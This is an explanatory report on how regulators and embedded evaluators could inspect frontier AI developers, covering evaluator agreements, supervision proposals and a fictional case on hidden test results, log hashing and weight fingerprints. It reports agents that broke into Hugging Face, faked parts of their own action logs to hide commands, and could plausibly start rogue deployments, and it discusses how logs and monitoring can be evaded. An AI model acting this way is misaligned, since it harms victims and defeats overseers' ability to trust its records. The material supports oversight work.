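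A company that receives such a demand can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order. The process can take months. The FTC Act also gives the agency access to the documents of a company under investigation "at all reasonable times", but in 1924 the Supreme Court refused to let it search two tobacco companies' papers without showing that the papers were relevant. The agency has relied on written demands ever since, and a developer that receives one knows exactly what officials want to see.

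### Searches so far

On 3 February 2026 Paris prosecutors searched the French offices of X, which had merged the year before with the AI developer xAI. The gendarmerie's cyber unit and Europol helped with the search. The prosecutors had opened their investigation in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of X's recommendation algorithm, and later widened it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced with xAI's Grok. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

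That search shows that an AI company's European office can be searched without notice even if no AI law provides for it. But it was a criminal search, and the suspected offences concerned what Grok and X had shown to the public. It did not test whether inspectors could assess how a developer trains or evaluates a model. The Paris office of a social network was also an unlikely place to find training logs, since xAI trains its models in the United States.

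In September 2023 the French competition authority, with a judge's approval, made an unannounced inspection of a company in the graphics card industry, which the press identified as Nvidia. Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI developers train their models. The inspection concerned the company's conduct in the market, not AI safety.

Commission officials have so far approached frontier developers less forcefully. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group of them planned to visit San Francisco for prearranged meetings with Anthropic to learn about its Mythos model. They had no right to enter an office in California, and the AI Act still does not give them one.

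The European Commission could already raid a frontier developer under competition law if it had serious indications of a cartel. An agreement between developers not to hire each other's researchers would be enough, as a no-hire agreement was for Delivery Hero and Glovo. Officials could then copy messages about hiring from senior managers' mailboxes. If the same managers had written about hiding a failed safety test, officials could use those messages only as a reason to open a separate investigation, which would begin with a letter to the developer.

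## Outside evaluators and inspectors who stay inside AI companies

In October 2026, while the European Commission was requesting documents from Anthropic, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had no legal right to be there and came at Anthropic's invitation. Standing access of this kind is the main alternative to surprise inspections. A company can make itself look better for a short visit, but it would struggle to keep that up for months in front of people working alongside its staff.

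Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model itself long before releasing it, and because much of the risk depends on the controls around the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Inspectors who arrive without notice can partly avoid this problem by reading logs from months earlier, but only if the company still has the logs and the inspectors know which ones to open.

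### METR's pilot with four developers

Several months before Anthropic gave METR desks, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote a public report on all four.

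METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

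The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier contracts had required it to submit reports for approval. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved information for the report, it could also withdraw without the public finding out, so a fifth company with the worst results could have joined and left without being mentioned.

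METR openly said that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reader of its post remarked that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. This dependence affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR seldom pushed back on redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is good practice anyway. Still, it had the same worry as the New York Fed official who feared that criticism would make Goldman Sachs less open.

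### Promises in September

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and former colleagues echoed the warning. Dario Amodei then offered outside evaluators desks and badges at the company on 12 September. Ough reports that evaluators would also see Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and could publish what access they had and had not received. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the plan within hours.

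Beyond expressing support, Altman vowed that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ough points out that OpenAI announced a unit in 2023 to work on controlling very capable AI and dissolved it within a year, which is some reason for caution about such promises. But he thinks Amodei's plan might last longer because it could help the companies avoid legislation.

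Later that month, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose four commitments included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. This was a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring a firm to read a few documents. An evaluator with an employee's access would see how the company produced those documents.

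On 18 September, Anthropic named the for-profit consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Accenture would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

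Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. American investment advisers similarly hire the accountants who make surprise visits to them. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but it plans to spend $1 billion on this new line of business and so has a reason to keep its first customer happy.

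### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It promised the METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

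METR had agreed to one review before the announcement, on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But readers had to trust that Anthropic was not vetoing reviews, because a vetoed review would never have appeared.

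On 5 November, METR published its first work under the new access, a review of Anthropic's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup matters because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than people can check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

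METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's risk report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two, and neither would METR without access to both documents.

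Most of the evidence for METR's broader conclusions stayed secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and might help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

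Government inspectors keep most of their evidence secret too. The public rarely sees the emails from a cartel raid until the case is over, if ever. But inspectors can act on what they find, and the company can challenge them before a judge who also sees the evidence. METR can only publish, so when Anthropic removes the evidence, readers have to rely mainly on METR's reputation. That may be enough when a well-known evaluator reaches a conclusion the company dislikes. It would be less convincing if an unknown firm, paid by the developer, reported that it had found no problems and that its reasons were confidential.

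### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research sends six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models try to undermine its controls, according to Apollo's paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team examines whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

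METR studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let METR set its own priorities within that run, take samples from the relevant checkpoints and read records of what the model did. A surprise inspector who spent a week in the building could hardly match that access. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run beforehand, so METR cannot switch halfway through if a smaller run looks more worrying.

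Goodfire examines what happens inside a model while it computes. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that might one day belong to the company it evaluates has a far larger conflict of interest than a bank examiner hoping for a job at a bank. Goodfire showed some independence by refusing, but OpenAI could make another offer.

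Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can examine a few models and many transcripts from earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it and must also approve the staff whom Transluce sends. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment.

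The main agreements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can hold back | What the evaluators can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | The most capable internal models, and information that each company supplies | Any non-public information about itself | Conclusions about the four companies as a group |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
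| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and test results | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, including what Apollo could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and every result about models that only OpenAI uses | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

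The limit on models that only OpenAI uses is the most serious one in the table, because the EU's rules may not cover those models either. Transluce will look at one or more of them and send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad result, but Transluce would not report it to anyone else.

Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by a junior employee. After a cartel raid, a company can correct such a remark, but the Commission already has it on file.

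### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Critics say that OpenAI has not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx compared the evaluators' position to that of an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

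OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

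The November terms fall short of a literal reading of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the agreements, because the evaluators are credible and no one forced OpenAI to let them in.

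There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow access. OpenAI has to worry about leaks, and six people with a precise question may learn more in four months than six people free to look around. The case for limiting access to the messages is weaker, because they often show what staff worried about and whether anyone listened. The next agreements will show whether OpenAI meant the first phase as a beginning. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

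### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The White House accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have now agreed to a timetable with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

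The commitments remain voluntary. They set no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators in their offices, so the timetable will probably have more effect at the other four companies. The timetable also gives outsiders something to check in January, which the original accord did not.

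### Officials with a right to stay

A law could give government officials the access that evaluators now have by invitation. In Peter Wills's version, the legislature would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. A developer that sent the supervisors away would have to give up the training.

Supervisors would begin with regular reports from the developer and then ask for more detail on anything that worried them. At first they might do little more than pass on good safety practices between developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Wills argues that this approach suits a field in which nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be. Supervisors would build up knowledge before writing rules, and they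 would learn about models that developers use internally, which an information request may miss.

If Congress chose supervision, the licence would also help make frontier AI a closely regulated industry in American law, which would settle part of the argument about surprise inspections.

Wills's paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish at the end of 2026, because alternatives such as Illinois's audit law and the AI Office's powers over models are only months old. But if a government waits years for results, the rules it has been testing may apply to models nobody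 uses any more.

Some advocates want a dedicated team of officials to supervise each developer continuously. The team would know the developer's systems and people, receive frequent reports and automatic data feeds, and be able to ask questions at any time. The officials would not necessarily need desks at the company. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices, although American nuclear inspectors, who have physical equipment to look at, have offices at power plants.

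One reason to keep inspectors inside AI companies, rather than send them periodically, is that companies learn to pass any examination whose timing and form they know in advance. Another is that AI changes quickly. An official who checked a sample of OpenAI's test logs every week would have had several chances, from May onwards, to notice its agents probing Hugging Face, while an annual inspection, even an unannounced one, would have had to fall in the right month.

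Dedicated teams are expensive, but there are few enough frontier developers to make them affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising six developers would take 90 to 120 officials, about three times the staff of the EU unit that evaluates models. The developers could pay for them through a compulsory fee, as banks often do. That would be safer than Anthropic's contract with Accenture, because a developer that disliked its supervisors could not switch to paying someone else.

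### Inspectors from a rival country

The most ambitious proposal, "whole-lab inspection", would put foreign officials inside AI companies. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Sceptics answered that the United States could not check whether China was slowing down too, at least until monitoring technology existed that protected secrets and resisted state tampering. Advocates of whole-lab inspection say human inspectors could do this checking now, without such technology.

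Under one plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could question staff and walk around the offices and data centres. Much of this material already exists because developers log their experiments to manage their computers. Inspectors could use AI to search it, then look into anything suspicious themselves. For example, they could check whether the largest computing jobs were training a forbidden model, or whether AI agents were starting training runs without human approval.

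Keeping inspectors inside AI companies would reveal far more than the occasional challenge inspections in the draft treaty on superintelligence. A large training run lasts weeks and uses a great many chips, so the inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it. They would be less likely to notice a small experiment that staff described as something else.

Governments have two obvious reasons to refuse, the first of which is secrecy. Inspectors from a rival government could remember what they read, even if their access were read-only. Supporters reply that developers' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs and through hackers, so inspectors would make little difference. Some secrets do leak, but that seems a poor reason to let a rival government read the rest.

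The second is that inspectors can watch only the sites they know about. A government could move its most sensitive work to a classified site and let inspectors into everything else. Under the proposal, investigators would count chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the computers at declared sites, and would use satellite images and electricity data to look for missing chips. This might reveal a hidden data centre, but not what its computers were doing. The two governments would also have to agree to the scheme, and their military and intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to object.

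Inspectors from a rival state would at least be hard for a company to win over. A Chinese official in San Francisco would have little prospect of a career at OpenAI and no wish to protect its reputation. Such inspectors would be more likely to treat every gap in the records as proof of cheating, or to invent suspicions so that they could see more of the code.

### What the guest needs from the host

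An embedded evaluator depends on the company for permission to be there. Transluce hopes OpenAI will give it broader access in early 2027, and a harsh report this winter could put that at risk even if OpenAI never made a threat. The right to publish unfavourable findings stops the company from suppressing them, but does not oblige it to invite the evaluator back.

A supervisor with a legal right of access would not depend on the developer to be let in, but would still need its engineers' help. A developer's records contain thousands of test runs, many with names that only the team that ran them would understand. Engineers who like a supervisor will explain which runs matter, while those who feel harassed may answer each question truthfully but volunteer nothing. Bank examiners deferred to banks even though no bank could evict them, so a legal right would remove only part of a supervisor's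 dependence on the developer.

An inspector who comes for three days without notice has little relationship to protect, but knows much less about where to look than a supervisor who stays at the company. Supervisors could therefore tell a separate inspection team where to look. Evaluators could also help a regulator decide what to ask for next, for example if Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused to show it certain tests. The refusal alone would probably not justify a surprise inspection, since a company can have good reasons to keep a file from an outsider. It might justify one if an employee had also complained about the same tests.

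A regulator that relies on embedded evaluators has to know when they lose access. An AI law could require evaluators to explain promptly why they left, as the SEC does for accountants who conduct surprise examinations. It could also require the developer to report any cut in evaluators' access. These duties would cost very little and would rule out the silent exits that METR allowed in its pilot. But if developers can still refuse evaluators altogether, some might prefer never to let them in.

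## Inspecting weights, logs and internal records without notice

Following one inspection of a developer from complaint to finding shows what inspectors could check in a few days and which steps must be done without notice.

### A hypothetical case: the missing test result

In this example, the developer, Northmere, and the law are both fictional. Before a developer releases a frontier model, it must report every result from a set of tests for dangerous abilities and identify the checkpoint it tested. It must keep its test logs for two years. A model that gets more than half the questions right on a biology test needs stronger safeguards before release.

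Northmere files its report on 3 August with a single biology score of 44 percent, and then releases the model. On 14 September an employee tells the regulator that the model had scored 61 percent on 18 July and that a manager left this result out. The employee did not keep a copy.

The result may exist only as a database entry and a folder of files. An information request would give the manager a chance to delete them, so the officials decide to inspect without notice.

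The officials first write a dated record of what the employee told them, because the European Commission lost its supermarket case for lack of such records. They also look for a ground for suspicion that does not rest on one person's word, and they find one in Northmere's report, which labels the test "run 3" but does not mention runs 1 and 2.

In the decision that sets the inspection's scope, the officials have to tell Northmere what they suspect without revealing who told them. If only four people knew about the 61 percent, mentioning it would let the manager narrow the source to those four. The officials therefore cover all the reportable tests of this model between 1 July and 3 August. The decision includes the test database, the storage that holds the checkpoints, and the messages of the test team and its managers, but excludes the training data, the model's design and all other models.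 The officials will have more to read than if they had named one test, but they protect the employee and may find other missing results. A judge approves the decision on a Friday, and the inspectors arrive on Monday 28 September.

### The first hour

At nine o'clock the inspectors hand Northmere an order to preserve data. At the same time, their colleagues serve similar orders on the cloud company that stores Northmere's checkpoints and the company that runs its chat service. These companies can keep copies that nobody at Northmere can delete.

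Northmere has to stop automatic deletion as well as manual deletion. Its chat service erases messages after 90 days, so the messages from 18 July would disappear on 16 October, less than three weeks after the inspection. If the employee had complained a month later, even an unannounced inspection would have come too late to save them.

A badly written order could lock every account and stop Northmere's engineers from fixing a fault in a model that people were using. The inspectors instead let everyone keep working and have the technicians remove only the right to delete the relevant files. Storage costs are not a good reason to object. At $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 40 checkpoints of two terabytes each for six months would cost $9,600.

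The inspectors could still lose access to the computers. Journalists have reported that the ride-hailing company Uber cut foreign offices off from its central systems during raids in the 2010s so that officials could not use the computers there. An AI developer might block access for good reasons. Its security software ought to lock an account that suddenly copies thousands of files, and its staff ought to suspect that strangers claiming to be inspectors could be thieves.

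The law could deal with both problems by requiring each developer to set up, in advance, a read-only account that the regulator can activate and a telephone number that the receptionist can ring to check the inspectors' identity. If access failed anyway, the inspectors could ask for an explanation and a deadline. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. To cover records held abroad, the order would also have to bind Northmere's parent company, if it had one.

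### What the test logs can prove

Two engineers from the regulator search the test database themselves and find three biology runs. The model scored 61 percent on 18 July, the run on 19 July crashed, and the model scored 44 percent on 22 July. Both completed runs used 200 questions.

The engineers copy these records and calculate a cryptographic hash of the copy, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the whole file. A widely used formula called SHA-256 gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Northmere and the inspectors both sign a note of the hash, so neither can later alter the copy without the other noticing.

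The hash shows that nobody has changed the log since Monday. It cannot show that the log was accurate in the first place, or that nobody changed it in August. Better record-keeping could partly fill that gap. Append-only storage lets a company add entries but not change or delete them until a set date. A company can also chain its log entries together, so that

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry).

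If someone changes the entry for 18 July, every later fingerprint changes too. A company could recalculate the whole chain, so the law should require it to send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every night. The regulator learns nothing about the tests from the fingerprint's 64 characters, but can use them to detect later changes to any entry made before the company sent them.

The nightly fingerprints also help verify time stamps. An administrator can set a company computer's clock to any time, so a time stamp alone is weak evidence. If the regulator received a fingerprint on 18 July, the entries it was computed from must have existed by then. Staff could not have written them in September and backdated them, the way workers at Ranbaxy's drug factory backdated paper records.

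Surprise does little about most of the ways in which a log can fail.

| What is wrong with the log | Does surprise help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would delete entries if they knew inspectors were coming | Yes, if the inspectors stop deletion at once | Append-only storage |
| The company deleted the log on schedule months ago | No | A legal minimum retention period |
| Someone changed an old entry before the complaint | Rarely | Fingerprints that the regulator already holds |
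| Nobody logged the test | No | Cloud bills, messages and employees |
| An AI agent falsified the record of its own actions | No | A logging system that the agent cannot reach |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of a developer's test logs, though it took place by invitation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

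The investigators worked mainly from the contents of that message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record so that it showed one command when they had run another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. The transcripts also lacked time stamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Other parts were missing, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted.

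An inspector arriving without notice would have found the same gaps. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A law on test logs should require developers to do this.

METR's investigation also shows that it matters who searches the records. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts it supplied by looking for signs of the break-in. After METR said the data might be incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR thought the additional data greatly strengthened its report. An inspector with the right to search OpenAI's systems could have run that search at the start.

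METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. It sets out the questions that outsiders should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. At OpenAI the investigators received the agents' unedited reasoning, talked to nine researchers in some depth and used a lot of computing power. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Northmere's inspectors would want the same material, along with the right to search for it themselves and to have the model switched back on.

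### Which checkpoint did Northmere test?

According to the log, Northmere used the same checkpoint on 18 and 22 July. But the log identifies the checkpoint only by name, and someone could have put different weights in a file with the same name. If Northmere had improved the model between the two runs, it could argue that the 61 percent figure came from a version it never released.

The inspectors settle this with fingerprints. Northmere's model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up two bytes of storage:

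1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A program that reads two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes to calculate the hash. The inspectors write down the hash's 64 characters and leave the weights where they are. They compare the hash with those the test system saved on both days and with the one in Northmere's report. They all match, so the two scores came from the same weights.

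Inspectors should bring their own hashing program and run it on a computer they have checked, because a rigged program could display the expected answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more secure method, in which a protected area of the chip calculates the model's hash while the model is running and signs it with a secret key. An outsider can then check that the developer tested and released the same model. Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory but thought that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a determined state. Companies are less powerful opponents than states, so a checked computer and a technician the inspectors watch are probably enough for company inspections.

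A mismatch between fingerprints is harder to interpret than a match. Developers often compress a model before release, for example by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. The compressed model may behave almost identically, but its fingerprint will be completely different. Scher and Thiergart note that developers also often modify models after outside evaluators have tested them, and suggest keeping a secure record of every version. Without such a record, the inspectors could ask Northmere to compress the tested checkpoint again and check whether the result has the same fingerprint as the released model. They could also give the tested and released versions the same questions and compare the answers.

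Even a perfect match does not show that Northmere has declared all its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking what a developer has declared from finding out whether it has left anything out. Northmere could have trained a second, more dangerous model and kept it for its own staff, and every fingerprint in the report would still be correct.

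Inspectors could look for an undeclared model by comparing a developer's logs with its use of computing power. Suppose cloud bills show that Northmere used 10,000 chips around the clock for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If its training and test logs account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are unexplained. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud billing records as a form of monitoring that governments could use now, although they do not cover computers that a developer owns.

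The missing hours might have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips or failed runs. Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and give an example in which a run takes 50% more computation than its operator declared. A gap like Northmere's is a reason to ask questions, but it is outside the scope of this inspection. The officials would need a new decision before they could search for another model.

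### Messages and interviews

The logs record what Northmere did, but inspectors need messages to learn why it left out a result. Suppose the people named in the decision exchanged 80,000 messages between 1 July and 3 August. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 222 hours to read them all, or more than five working weeks.

A keyword search would be quicker but would miss messages that use a nickname for the test. An AI model can search by meaning. If it picks out 2,000 messages, one inspector can read them in a day. To check what it has missed, the inspectors could read a random 1,500 of the remaining 78,000. Even if none of those is relevant, the inspectors can be only 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.2 percent of the rest are, so up to roughly 150 relevant messages could remain unread.

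METR's investigators had to rely on AI much more heavily. Many of OpenAI's transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and METR said it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. But its AI agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. METR was particularly concerned that its agents described other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

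METR did this analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. OpenAI also provided the computing for the analysis, worth about $400,000, and raised METR's usage limit tenfold between the first and third visits. Inspectors who arrive unannounced cannot expect so much help. A regulator should have its own computers and search a developer's messages with a model made by someone else, to avoid a conflict of interest and to keep the developer from seeing what the inspectors ask.

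At Northmere, the inspectors seal their copies of messages to and from lawyers for an independent person to sort. Among the other messages, they find one from 23 July in which the manager suggests calling the first run "exploratory" and leaving it out of the report. The message is damaging, but a manager who honestly thought the law covered only final tests might have written the same thing.

Well-timed interviews can help the inspectors tell the difference. On Monday afternoon people at Northmere have had little time to agree on a story, but the inspectors have not yet read the messages. By Thursday the inspectors know what to ask, but everyone has had three days to talk. The inspectors therefore hold short interviews on Monday and longer ones later in the week.

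On Monday the manager says that the run on 18 July contained a setup error. An engineer, interviewed separately, does not remember one, and the log does not show one. Baker and colleagues say that governments could use interviews with relatively little preparation, but warn that how well interviews work depends on whether people can lie undetected. An inspector who already has the logs can check the answers against them.

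### Running the test again

The inspectors still have to decide whether the first result was a mistake. With 200 questions, some difference between two runs is normal. The standard error of a score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For both runs it is about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 4.9 points for the difference between them. The actual difference is 17 points, nearly three and a half times as large. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

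The settings in the log explain the difference between the two results. The model could search scientific papers and run code on 18 July but not on 22 July. The inspectors have Northmere's technicians load the checkpoint onto an isolated computer and repeat the test five times with the tools switched on. The scores range from 58 to 63 percent, so the first result was sound and Northmere should have reported it.

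The regulator can now order stronger safeguards before the manager's intentions are clear. Northmere could still argue that the law did not cover exploratory runs, so a real law should define which runs a developer must report. Otherwise the regulator could lose in court even if inspectors found every missing result.

Inspecting without notice protected the log entries and messages but made little difference to the last test. As long as Northmere had kept the checkpoint, the model would have scored about the same after a month's notice.

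### Keeping the weights safe from inspectors

An inspector could copy Northmere's two terabytes of weights onto a drive smaller than a phone, and anyone who stole that drive could run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. A regulator that collected weights from six developers would be a more attractive target for thieves than any one of them.

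Outside evaluators face this problem too. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but a key to an unreleased model would have been much more valuable to them.

The simplest precaution is to leave the weights on the developer's computers. Inspectors, always working in pairs, can calculate fingerprints and run tests there while the developer checks that no storage device leaves the room. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, where confidential material is examined by a separate team that plays no part in commercial decisions. They also want test environments that stop a developer from watching or influencing an auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have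 tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Test logs also need protection. Northmere's logs contain the model's answers to questions about dangerous biology, and those answers may be more harmful in the wrong hands than anything in the messages. The inspectors could take the scores and settings and leave the answers at Northmere on an encrypted drive that neither side can open alone.

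International inspectors of chemical plants have a similar problem, since a company may have legitimate secrets in the same building as a suspected weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this with "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host country may cover sensitive equipment, remove unrelated papers and switch off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. It may also have inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. But if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

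Under managed access, an AI developer could hide code unrelated to the suspected breach, or let inspectors choose 50 test runs at random from a list of 5,000. A program could search the training records and report only whether a run exceeded a legal limit. Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres, where inspectors might see enough to rule out a forbidden training run without learning exactly what the chips were doing.

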